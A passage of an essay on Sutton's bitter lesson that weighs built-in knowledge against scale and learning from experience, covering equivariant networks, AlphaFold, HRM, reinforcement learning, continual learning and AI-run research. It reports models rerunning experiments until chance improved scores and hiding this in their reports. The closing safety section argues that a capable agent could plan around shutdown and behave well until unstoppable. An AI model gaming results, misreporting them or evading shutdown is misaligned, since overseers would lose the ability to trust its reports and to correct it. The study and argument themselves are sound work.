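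Transformers also needed less data than they first seemed to. Dosovitskiy's team got 77.9 percent accuracy from a medium-sized transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook raised this to 81.8 percent, largely by training on cropped, distorted and blended versions of the pictures. Like AlexNet's shifted and mirrored copies, these versions supplied knowledge about pictures through the data instead of the network.

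### Symmetries of physical space

When a molecule is rotated, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, but researchers can design an equivariant network, whose output always rotates with its input. Equivariant networks are a good test of Sutton's argument because he lists symmetries among the things designers should leave out, and these symmetries hold exactly.

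Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, simulated 400,000 scenes in which rigid objects fall and collide. A network saw each scene at two moments and had to predict the next. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one, using between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations for training, and fitted these curves:

- Standard: error = 1.03 / C^0.268
- Equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

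C is the number of calculations. The equivariant network had about half the standard network's error at every computing budget tested. By the first formula, the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error and match the equivariant network. If extrapolated, the curves would meet at about 10^27 calculations. But the difference between the exponents is within the margin of error, and 10^27 is a hundred million times the largest budget tested, so the curves are weak evidence of what would happen at that scale.

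When the researchers limited the number of scenes, the standard network fell much further behind. It caught up once they randomly rotated and shifted the scenes during training, as long as it trained on them thousands of times.

The advantage in computation may also be smaller in practice. Equivariant networks use current chips less efficiently than networks with less built-in structure, which is another example of Hooker's point about hardware. Brehmer and colleagues report that two networks with the same number of calculations could differ by as much as tenfold in training time. A difference that large would cancel most of a thirteenfold saving.

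Even the standard transformer included some human knowledge. The researchers built into both networks the fact that each object keeps its shape, because early trials showed that this helped substantially.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect for molecules. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The networks differed in how much detail about directions and angles they could represent while respecting the symmetry. For each kind, the error fell as a power of the computation:

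| Network | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| Symmetry, with simple directions | 0.173 | 33% |
| Symmetry, with distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| Symmetry, with the most detailed directions | 0.403 | 60% |

Here the benefit of built-in structure grows with computation, whereas Sutton would expect it to shrink. By the test suggested in the previous section, this counts against his lesson for this kind of knowledge. The networks differ in other ways too, but even within the most detailed design, error fell faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let the network represent finer directions. The ranking also held when they measured training time instead of calculations. Penalising the plain network for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent.

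The study's main weakness is its small scale. Each network had to fit on a single graphics processor, and nobody knows whether the same trends hold for networks as large as those companies train. The study also omits ordinary transformers, an important competitor, because they were too unstable on this task.

### From AlphaFold 2 to simpler models

Protein structure prediction has moved in the opposite direction. AlphaFold 2, released in 2020, had a lot of specialised structure built in. It compared a protein with related ones from other species, because positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact. It kept a table of how each pair of amino acids was related and corrected each entry using the pair's relationships to other amino acids, because the distances between three points constrain one another. Its last stage placed the parts in space using a method that worked the same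 way however the protein was rotated.

In 2024 AlphaFold 3 replaced the last stage with a more general method, in which a network starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure. The designers showed the network randomly rotated examples instead of building in rotational symmetry. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor on groups of proteins bound together, and it could also handle DNA and drug molecules. But it kept the table of pairs and the corrections based on triangles.

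SimpleFold, which Apple researchers published in 2025, dropped those as well. It is built from standard transformer blocks, and its largest version has 3 billion parameters, compared with fewer than 100 million in AlphaFold 2. On one common test, it achieved more than 95 percent of AlphaFold 2's performance on most measures.

SimpleFold only partly supports the bitter lesson. It shows that good predictions no longer require AlphaFold 2's specialised design, but nobody has shown that researchers could have skipped that design. SimpleFold trained on about 9 million structures, nearly all of them predicted by AlphaFold 2 and other programs. Laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 when AlphaFold 2 was trained, so SimpleFold learned from data that AlphaFold 2 had made possible. It also used a language model trained on protein sequences, which had already learned much of the information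 AlphaFold 2 got by comparing sequences across species.

### When data make concepts unnecessary

Economists have studied the same trade-off in human learners. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) describes a farmer who wants to know how well two fertilizers work. If the farmer knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, they can learn something about both from one trial that combines them. Without this knowledge, the farmer has no reason to expect the two fertilizers to have similar effects.

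In their model, knowledge is valuable because it reduces uncertainty about the effects, measured as variance. Suppose the variance for each fertilizer is 1 before any trials, the correlation between the two effects is 0.8, and the random variation in each harvest has a variance of 10. The model's formulas then give these reductions in the average variance:

| Trials | With the concept | Without it | Value of the concept |
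|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.001 |

The concept helps little at first, because a single noisy harvest teaches the farmer almost nothing with or without it. It helps most at about nine trials and eventually stops helping, since anyone with a thousand harvests can measure both effects directly. Davies and Sankar prove that this rise and fall occurs throughout their model, except when all the concepts explain equally much. They also prove that someone who knows more concepts never needs more observations to do equally well, and often needs fewer. In a related experiment in Uganda, farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only data.

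The value disappears only if the farmer can try any combination. If every trial uses the two fertilizers in equal amounts, no number of harvests will show how their effects differ. This matters for AI because developers rarely have unlimited data of every kind. They lack it for robot hands, for example.

The model also assumes that the concepts are true, so it can't show what happens to a farmer who believes in the wrong nutrient. The symmetries of space are as certain as any knowledge a designer could use. Copying the brain carries more risk of a false assumption, because theories of how it works are much less certain.

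### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A small model from 2025 provided an unusually clear test of copying the brain, because other researchers took it apart soon after its release. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based their design on three features of the brain: it processes information at several levels, higher levels work more slowly, and feedback connections let it refine its first impressions. The model (HRM) has a fast module for details and a slow one for planning, and works like this:

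1. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed.
2. The slow module takes in the result and updates its own state once, which gives the fast module a new starting point.
3. After a few of these cycles, the model produces a complete answer.
4. It then either stops or starts another round from where it left off, to improve the answer.

HRM had 27 million parameters and trained on only about 1,000 puzzles, plus altered copies of them, with no pretraining on text. Wang and colleagues reported that it solved very hard sudokus and mazes on which language models scored zero. It also scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent. Language models have since passed 90 percent, but HRM's score was remarkably high for such a small model.

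ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 percent. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes experiments that changed one part of the model at a time. When researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 percentage points of the original without any tuning. HRM used more computation, which may explain some of the difference. The number of refinement rounds mattered much more. Allowing a second round during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it.

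ARC Prize also found that HRM had learned less about puzzles in general than it seemed. The model receives a code number for each puzzle instead of the example grids, so it can only attempt puzzles whose examples it trained on. When the researchers trained it only on examples from the puzzles in the public test, it still scored 31 percent on that test, compared with 41 percent for the full version.

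Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, using sudoku. They removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The new version did as well as the original or slightly better, and training time fell from 4 hours 21 minutes to 1 hour 48 minutes. Poggio has spent his career looking for principles shared by brains and machines, so he had no obvious reason to want the hierarchy to fail.

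Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design further. Her Tiny Recursive Model repeatedly applies a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1. After training on 1,000 examples, it solved 87 percent of the hard sudokus, compared with 55 percent for HRM. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, attribute much of the sudoku score to two more ordinary changes. These were training for longer on larger batches and replacing the transformer's attention with fixed connections between positions. Replacing attention raised the score from about 75 to 87 percent, because the relationships between the squares of a sudoku never change. Attention still worked better on large mazes. The fixed connections are another built-in assumption that helps where it is true, but this one came from the puzzle rather than the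 brain.

Ge and Liao also describe an even simpler version by Liao and Poggio, which keeps only one internal state but gives the network its starting point again at every step. It matched the Tiny Recursive Model on sudoku, but did much worse when the starting point wasn't given again. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study of what happens inside HRM, likewise describes step-by-step refinement and reports that standard tools for interpreting networks fail on HRM.

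Supporters of brain-inspired AI can fairly say that one of the three borrowed ideas worked, since repeated refinement corresponds to the brain's feedback connections. But engineers already had this idea. ARC Prize compares the loop to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and Ge, Liao and Poggio show that HRM's training closely resembles that of image generators, which turn noise into a picture in small steps. The two ideas more specific to the brain, separate levels and different speeds, added little. The brain was a useful source of ideas here, but each one still needed to be tested.

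### Training on human judgments of similarity

Copying people has worked better when researchers measured what people do instead of guessing how their brains do it. In one common experiment, people see three pictures and choose the odd one out, which shows how they organise concepts. Most people would group a lizard with an elephant rather than with a leaf, but a vision network might group the lizard with the leaf because both are green.

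Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, used millions of these choices in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. They adjusted one vision model until it made the same choices as people, then used it to produce a much larger set of human-like judgments on ordinary photographs, and trained other vision models on those judgments. The resulting models agreed better with people, including on new kinds of comparison. They were also better at learning categories from very few examples and at recognising objects in unusual pictures.

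In an earlier study, from 2024, Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues adjusted several vision models using human judgments about which of two pictures looked more like a third. The models got better at counting objects, estimating depth and finding similar pictures, but worse at some ordinary classification tasks.

Unlike HRM, these methods use data about people, so they don't depend on a theory of the brain being right. They also adjust a network that has already learned from many pictures, so human judgments act as a preference that other evidence can outweigh. In the terms used earlier, this is training on human output to copy human cognition. Sutton might object to the human data, but it improved the models' ability to generalise, which is what he wants from a learning system.

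### Whether better models become more like brains

If the brain's methods were the best, models should become more like brains as they improve, even if nobody intended it. Vision models did this for a while. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues at MIT found that the better a network recognised objects, the better its internal activity predicted the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex.

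The relationship has since weakened. Abdülkadir Gökce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions and reported in 2024 that larger models kept getting closer to human behaviour, while their match to brain activity levelled off. Networks with stronger built-in assumptions, such as convolution, reached a given match to brain activity with less computation, similar to the saving from correct structure in the invented example. Unlike in that example, some mismatch remained for every kind of network.

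Other measures show a decline in resemblance to people. Thomas Fel and colleagues at Brown University compared 84 networks with records of which parts of a picture people rely on to recognise an object. The most accurate networks relied on parts increasingly different from those people use. But when the researchers trained networks to use the same parts as people, their accuracy rose too. The conflict between accuracy and resemblance therefore came from ordinary training and was not inevitable.

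Whether larger language models resemble people more closely also depends on the measure. In 2023 Richard Antonello and colleagues found that larger models were better than smaller ones at predicting brain activity in people listening to stories. The same year, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. People slow down at words they don't expect, such as rare names. Large models are trained on so much text that they predict these words better than human readers do, so their predictions match human reading less closely.

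## Whether learning from experience can replace human data

Sutton expects systems built on human text to stop improving as the useful text runs out, and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In a July 2026 interview, which 金叶子 (2026) published as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he said that within eight years learning from experience would be as widely accepted as language models are now. Patel, by contrast, expects text-trained systems to keep improving through reinforcement learning and then help build whatever replaces them.

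Many laboratories hope to make up for the shortage of text with synthetic data, meaning data generated by models or programs. Sutton told Sequoia that this was "a big mistake". Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Nobody could generate the right training data without first working out how such a drone should fly, but the drone could learn from its own flights. The argument is strong for robots but weaker in mathematics, where a proof checker can filter out incorrect generated proofs.

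### What text-first systems could do by late 2026

Text-first systems have not levelled off so far. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists two recent advances by language models among others. One is a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Another is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. No human text contained these results, so a system that starts from human text can go beyond it.

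METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026.

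METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

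Progress this fast is hard to reconcile with a plateau. But it came partly from learning from experience, since reinforcement learning produced much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics.

The models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

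Models are also less consistent than their best results suggest. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Occasional errors matter in long tasks, because an agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, with no chance to correct itself, would finish fifty steps without a mistake only about 22 percent of the time.

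Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. That fits Sutton's view that language is only part of intelligence. He told Sequoia that language was perhaps 20 or 25 percent of it, but gave no basis for the number. Kelly and colleagues used only questions based on ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so their results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

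### Mathematics and the empirical world

Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because researchers already have its transition model, as they do for games. The proof checker Lean, for example, determines exactly what remains to be proved after each step. He told Sequoia that there were "no instances" of a system that had to learn its model and then planned with it, although he half expected a counterexample.

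Several systems have planned with a learned model, including MuZero and V-JEPA 2, which planned a robot arm's movements. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, as OaK is supposed to do, and this version is harder to refute. V-JEPA 2 predicts what a scene will look like a moment later, but not what will follow from taking a job or flying to another city.

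The distinction between mathematics and the empirical world also doesn't explain where current systems do well. They do well at programming, which is partly empirical because programmers often have to run their code to see what it does. They now make some progress in AI research too, which is more empirical, since nobody can deduce which network will learn best without training it. The speed and cost of checking a result seem to matter more than whether it follows from assumptions. Most of what people do at work and at home is slow or expensive to check, so Sutton's objection still applies widely.

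### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason without seeing any worked solutions after pretraining. Its name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but R1-Zero did not start from scratch, because DeepSeek built it from a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

They then gave it problems in mathematics and programming. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. The training rule compared each attempt with the others in its group:

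advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, without identifying which step was wrong.

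On a competition for American school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check its work. But its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on thousands of readable examples.

Researchers disagree about whether such training adds abilities or draws out existing ones. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved more problems. An invented example shows how this can happen:

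| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Here, training made the model much more reliable on A but removed its small chance of solving B.

Another 2025 study, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, supports the view that training draws out abilities a model already has. They rewarded a small mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have strengthened habits from pretraining. But they did little for models from other families. Evidence against the view comes from Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, who trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks.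 It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt.

The two positions disagree less than they appear to. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would eventually write any proof, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of success is of no practical use. If reinforcement learning raises that chance to one in two, it has added a usable ability, even though pretraining made the first success possible in practice. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that models can do without human solutions, but not that they can do without human text.

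### Systems that learned without human data

Outside games, the clearest successes without human examples are in narrow tasks. In 2022 a team at Berkeley put a robot dog on its back and let it learn to walk by trial and error, with no simulator and no demonstrations. It learned a model of how its movements changed what it sensed, practised inside that model, and was walking within an hour. In 2023 Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift learned by reinforcement learning rather than by copying pilots, but its engineers built the simulator it practised in, corrected the simulator with data from real flights, and designed a separate system to locate the gates.

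DeepMind's AlphaTensor, also from 2022, learned to find faster ways to multiply matrices without studying known methods. Its designers turned the problem into a game with exact rules, so it is only a partial exception to the pattern seen in games.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system from a team led by researchers at Tsinghua, comes closer to general reasoning. Its model invents programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. Despite the name, the model had already been pretrained on human text. The robot dog and the drone learned their skills without imitation, but neither can hold a conversation or write a program. The strongest general systems of 2026 all start from text.

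### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A system that learns continually must avoid both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, the gradual loss of the ability to learn. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, after a network they had taught to add one to a number quickly lost that ability as it learned to add two.

Forgetting happens because different pieces of knowledge share weights. Suppose a model answers question A by adding two weights and question B by using only the first weight. Both weights are 1, so it answers A with 2, which is correct. Training it to answer B with 3 raises the first weight to 3, which changes its answer to A to 4. The weights 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training on B alone doesn't change the second weight, because B doesn't use it.

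Developers avoid this by mixing old and new examples in large batches. An agent with a single stream of experience can't do that unless it stores past examples. Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable" with a separate step size for each weight. In this example, a tiny step size on the first weight would protect A, but the model would then need another weight to learn B.

A network can also lose plasticity because some of its units stop working. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training pushes its weights so far that the total is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero, receives no error signal and may never recover. Plasticity also declines because weights tend to grow, which makes them harder to change, and because units come to duplicate one another.

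People keep much of their plasticity as adults. Javed mentioned patients who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

### Continual backpropagation

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated loss of plasticity on a large scale in *Nature* in 2024, and proposed a remedy. Continual backpropagation trains a network in the usual way but keeps replacing its least useful units:

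1. The network learns from a new example by ordinary backpropagation.
2. The algorithm updates a running measure of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer.
3. At a slow, fixed rate, it picks the unit with the lowest measure. It ignores recently added units, which have not yet had time to become useful.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the newcomer does not disturb the network's output before it has learned anything.

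The measure in step 2 is:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

If a unit typically outputs 0.5 and the absolute values of its outgoing weights add up to 2, its utility settles near 1. A unit that outputs 0.1 and has weights that total 0.3 settles near 0.03, so the algorithm replaces it first. In a layer of 1,000 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, the algorithm replaces one unit every ten steps.

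In the main experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of ImageNet pictures apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. After 5,000 pairs, a network trained with continual backpropagation was still learning well. Some older methods that keep weights small also helped, but less.

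The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the floor's friction changed every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learner walked well at first, then got steadily worse. One that used continual backpropagation and kept its weights small continued to adapt.

These are good results for loss of plasticity, but the picture experiment does not address forgetting, because the researchers tested the network only on the current pair. The networks were also tiny compared with language models. Later in 2024, another Alberta group, Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood, made progress on a related problem. They trained deep reinforcement learners that used each experience once and then discarded it. The learners were about as efficient as standard methods that store experiences and replay them many times.

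In May 2026, Sutton told an audience at MIT that researchers had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still lacked it, according to The Tech. He hopes that combining separate step sizes with continual backpropagation will provide it within a couple of years. His central prediction depends on reliable continual learning, which no one has yet shown in a large network.

### Learning rules that machines discover

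Temporal-difference learning and continual backpropagation are themselves human discoveries. Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a machine could find its own learning rule, and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*, in 2025. It involves two levels of learning:

1. Many agents play different games. Besides choosing actions, each agent makes some extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
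2. A second network, the rule, looks at what an agent did, predicted and received. It tells the agent what its actions and predictions should have been.
3. The agent adjusts itself towards these targets.
4. After several adjustments, the researchers' program measures whether the agent gets more reward and changes the rule accordingly.

A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat all the human-designed rules in the comparison on those games, including MuZero's. It also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it. A rule discovered on a more varied set of 103 environments did even better on unfamiliar ones. The extra predictions rose before important events such as large rewards, and the rule used later predictions to correct earlier ones, much as Sutton's method does.

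DiscoRL is probably the best recent example of the approach *The Bitter Lesson* recommends, because it replaces a piece of expert design with computation. The researchers still supplied a good deal, including an ordinary value function for every agent in addition to the unspecified predictions. Performance fell when they removed the value function. All the environments were simulations in which an agent could fail millions of times with little consequence.

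### AI systems that do AI research

Another way to discover better methods is to let language models do research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this training from fairly vague instructions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect on a whole company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably contributed most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

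If the estimate is right, it favours Patel's prediction, but it doesn't show whether the models find new principles or just quickly apply what people already know.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When AI Designs AI* by giving six AI agents six research tasks, such as recognising bird species and forecasting the weather, and comparing the results with 327 human entries. Each agent did every task with and without a set of human papers and code. It had 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions. An agent matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 runs, but 8 of those were on a single task, classifying emotions in text.

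The researchers also broke each method into modules, such as the type of network and the way of combining predictions, and counted how many modules differed from the nearest human method. About 45 percent of the agents' methods matched a human design exactly, and another 28 percent differed in one module. The researchers report that 96.8 percent fell within the space of human designs. That figure slightly overstates the lack of novelty, because it includes methods that made a new choice within a familiar module, but only 4.7 percent of the choices were new.

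The human papers improved the result in 20 of 36 matched comparisons, worsened it in 15 and made no difference in one. Tossing a coin 35 times would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The effect also varied widely between agents. On a task about predicting links in a network, the papers raised one agent's score from 0.18 to 0.50 and lowered another's from 0.20 to 0.10.

The experiment mainly shows that giving agents papers doesn't ensure they read them. The agents opened only 5.4 percent of the papers they received, and those without papers had still learned from a great deal of research during pretraining, so it would be wrong to conclude that human knowledge doesn't help.

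*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses human papers more systematically. A language model proposes a design, a program trains and tests it, and another model writes a report interpreting the result. Each new proposal draws on these reports and on notes from human papers. In one project, the system used notes from about 100 papers to look for a more efficient replacement for the transformer's attention. Over 1,773 rounds, it produced 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, the human design it started from.

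The researchers trained five of these designs at a larger scale. The best of them beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, almost three times the lead of Mamba2, a strong human design. But most of that lead came from the tests that had guided the search:

| Design | Average on tests used in the search | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 |
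| Best *ASI-Evolve* design overall | 57.28 | 44.99 |

On the other tests, the best design's lead over DeltaNet was only 0.25 points.

Xu and colleagues also traced where the ideas in the designs came from. Across all the designs, 51.7 percent of the ideas came from the human papers, 38.2 percent came from the system's own earlier trials, and 10.1 percent were new. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from the system's own trials was higher, at 44.8 percent, and the share of new ideas was lower, at 6.6 percent. The system relied more on its own findings as it gained experience.

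To test whether the system needed the papers, the researchers removed them on a simpler problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The system started slowly, then jumped to higher scores and kept improving. Sutton would predict this pattern, in which prior knowledge helps early and matters less later. But the language model still had its knowledge from pretraining, and the researchers ran each version only three times.

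Epoch AI's test produced a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a new way to train language models. It compared their results with SDPO, a human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent for either model to have seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently copied older methods and achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their reports.

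The models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after some disappointing experiments.

The two studies set different standards. *ASI-Evolve* only had to beat a baseline and had hundreds of rounds to do it. People had chosen the problem, written the scoring program and arranged for trials on small models before large ones. The models in Epoch AI's study had to manage a whole project themselves and match a particular human success. Current systems seem able to improve a design when someone has set up a good search, but not yet to organise the search reliably themselves. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, likewise found no fundamentally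 new method when it let several models run experiments without internet access, and the ingredients that worked all resembled existing ones.

These results partly support both sides. Search and automatic feedback produced the improvements, as Sutton would expect, but the proposals came from models trained on human text. Nobody has run such a system using a model trained without human text to generate the proposals.

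### What the new companies have published

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton's view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. In *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Cole (2026) describes the company as in its earliest stages. According to Oak Lab's website, its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts.

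Javed admitted to Sequoia that this is impossible with today's hardware, because just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton answered that he expects a hundredfold gain over ten years, which would bring a system that needs 2,000 watts now down to 20. Nobody has built the 2,000-watt version. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, which he thinks is why companies with products to sell won't pursue them. He may be right, but his prediction means that poor early results would not count against Oak Lab's approach.

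Sutton is also involved in a project in Beijing that he calls a robot kindergarten. Most robots break if they experiment for long, so the project aims to build robots that can survive months of trial and error. If it works, it could supply the real-world experience that his argument depends on.

David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data. The best-known evidence for its approach, including AlphaZero and DiscoRL, comes from his years at DeepMind.

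LeCun's company, AMI Labs, can cite more recent research, though much of it comes from his work with academic colleagues. In November 2025 he and Randall Balestriero published LeJEPA, a simpler way to stop a JEPA from giving every scene the same summary. It spreads the summaries evenly in all directions, like a round cloud of points. In March 2026 LeCun and others used this idea in LeWorldModel, which learns to predict the results of actions directly from video frames. It has about 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and can plan simple tasks such as pushing a block into place.

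According to 金叶子, Sutton counts LeCun's company among those that focus on learning from experience. But LeWorldModel learned from recordings of actions that other programs or people had chosen, and it received no rewards. So it supports LeCun's view that a system can learn how the world works by watching more than it supports Sutton's view that the system has to act.

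## What each strategy implies for safety

Sutton's agents must act to learn, so they make their mistakes in the world. A strategy could therefore produce the best-performing machines and still be the wrong choice if people could not predict or correct them.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

Silver and Sutton accept that their programme increases some risks. An agent that pursues a long-term goal on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in. If it also moves away from human data and human ways of thinking, it may be harder to interpret.

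"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that learning from experience brings three safety benefits as well as risks. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and it can notice that its behaviour is upsetting someone. Second, people can correct its reward as it learns. Third, physical experience takes time, which may slow down AI systems that improve themselves. A new drug, for example, still needs trials, however good its designer.

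The time needed to check results slows AI least in the areas where it is advancing fastest, such as coding and mathematics, because a computer can check code or a proof in seconds. Adaptation also makes it harder to rely on tests done before release. People use a released language model with the same weights that developers tested, but if an agent keeps changing its weights, last month's test results may no longer describe it.

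Most of the safety case therefore depends on the correctable reward, as in the earlier example of the fitness coach. Silver and Sutton argue that if a machine were set to maximise paperclips, signs of human concern would likewise change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when someone games them, and admit that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

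### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on giving reinforcement learners safe goals, agrees that learning from experience will produce very capable agents. But he argues that the proposal does not specify which reward would make them safe.

Goals can go wrong in two ways. The reward may favour behaviour that nobody wanted, as when a boat in a racing game scored points by driving in circles instead of finishing the course. The agent may also learn values that differ from the reward. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug. The drug would produce a large reward in the brain, but the person's value function assigns it a low value in advance. Some addicts even take medicine that stops a drug from feeling good, in effect editing their own reward. This is sensible for a person, but worrying in a machine that its designers hope to control through reward.

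Developers usually deal with such problems by watching what the agent does and then changing the reward or the environment. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and then fail. A good enough planner would anticipate being switched off and plan around it like any other obstacle, behaving well until nobody could stop it.

He thinks user feedback has the same weakness. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 100 measurements:

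reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₀₀m₁₀₀

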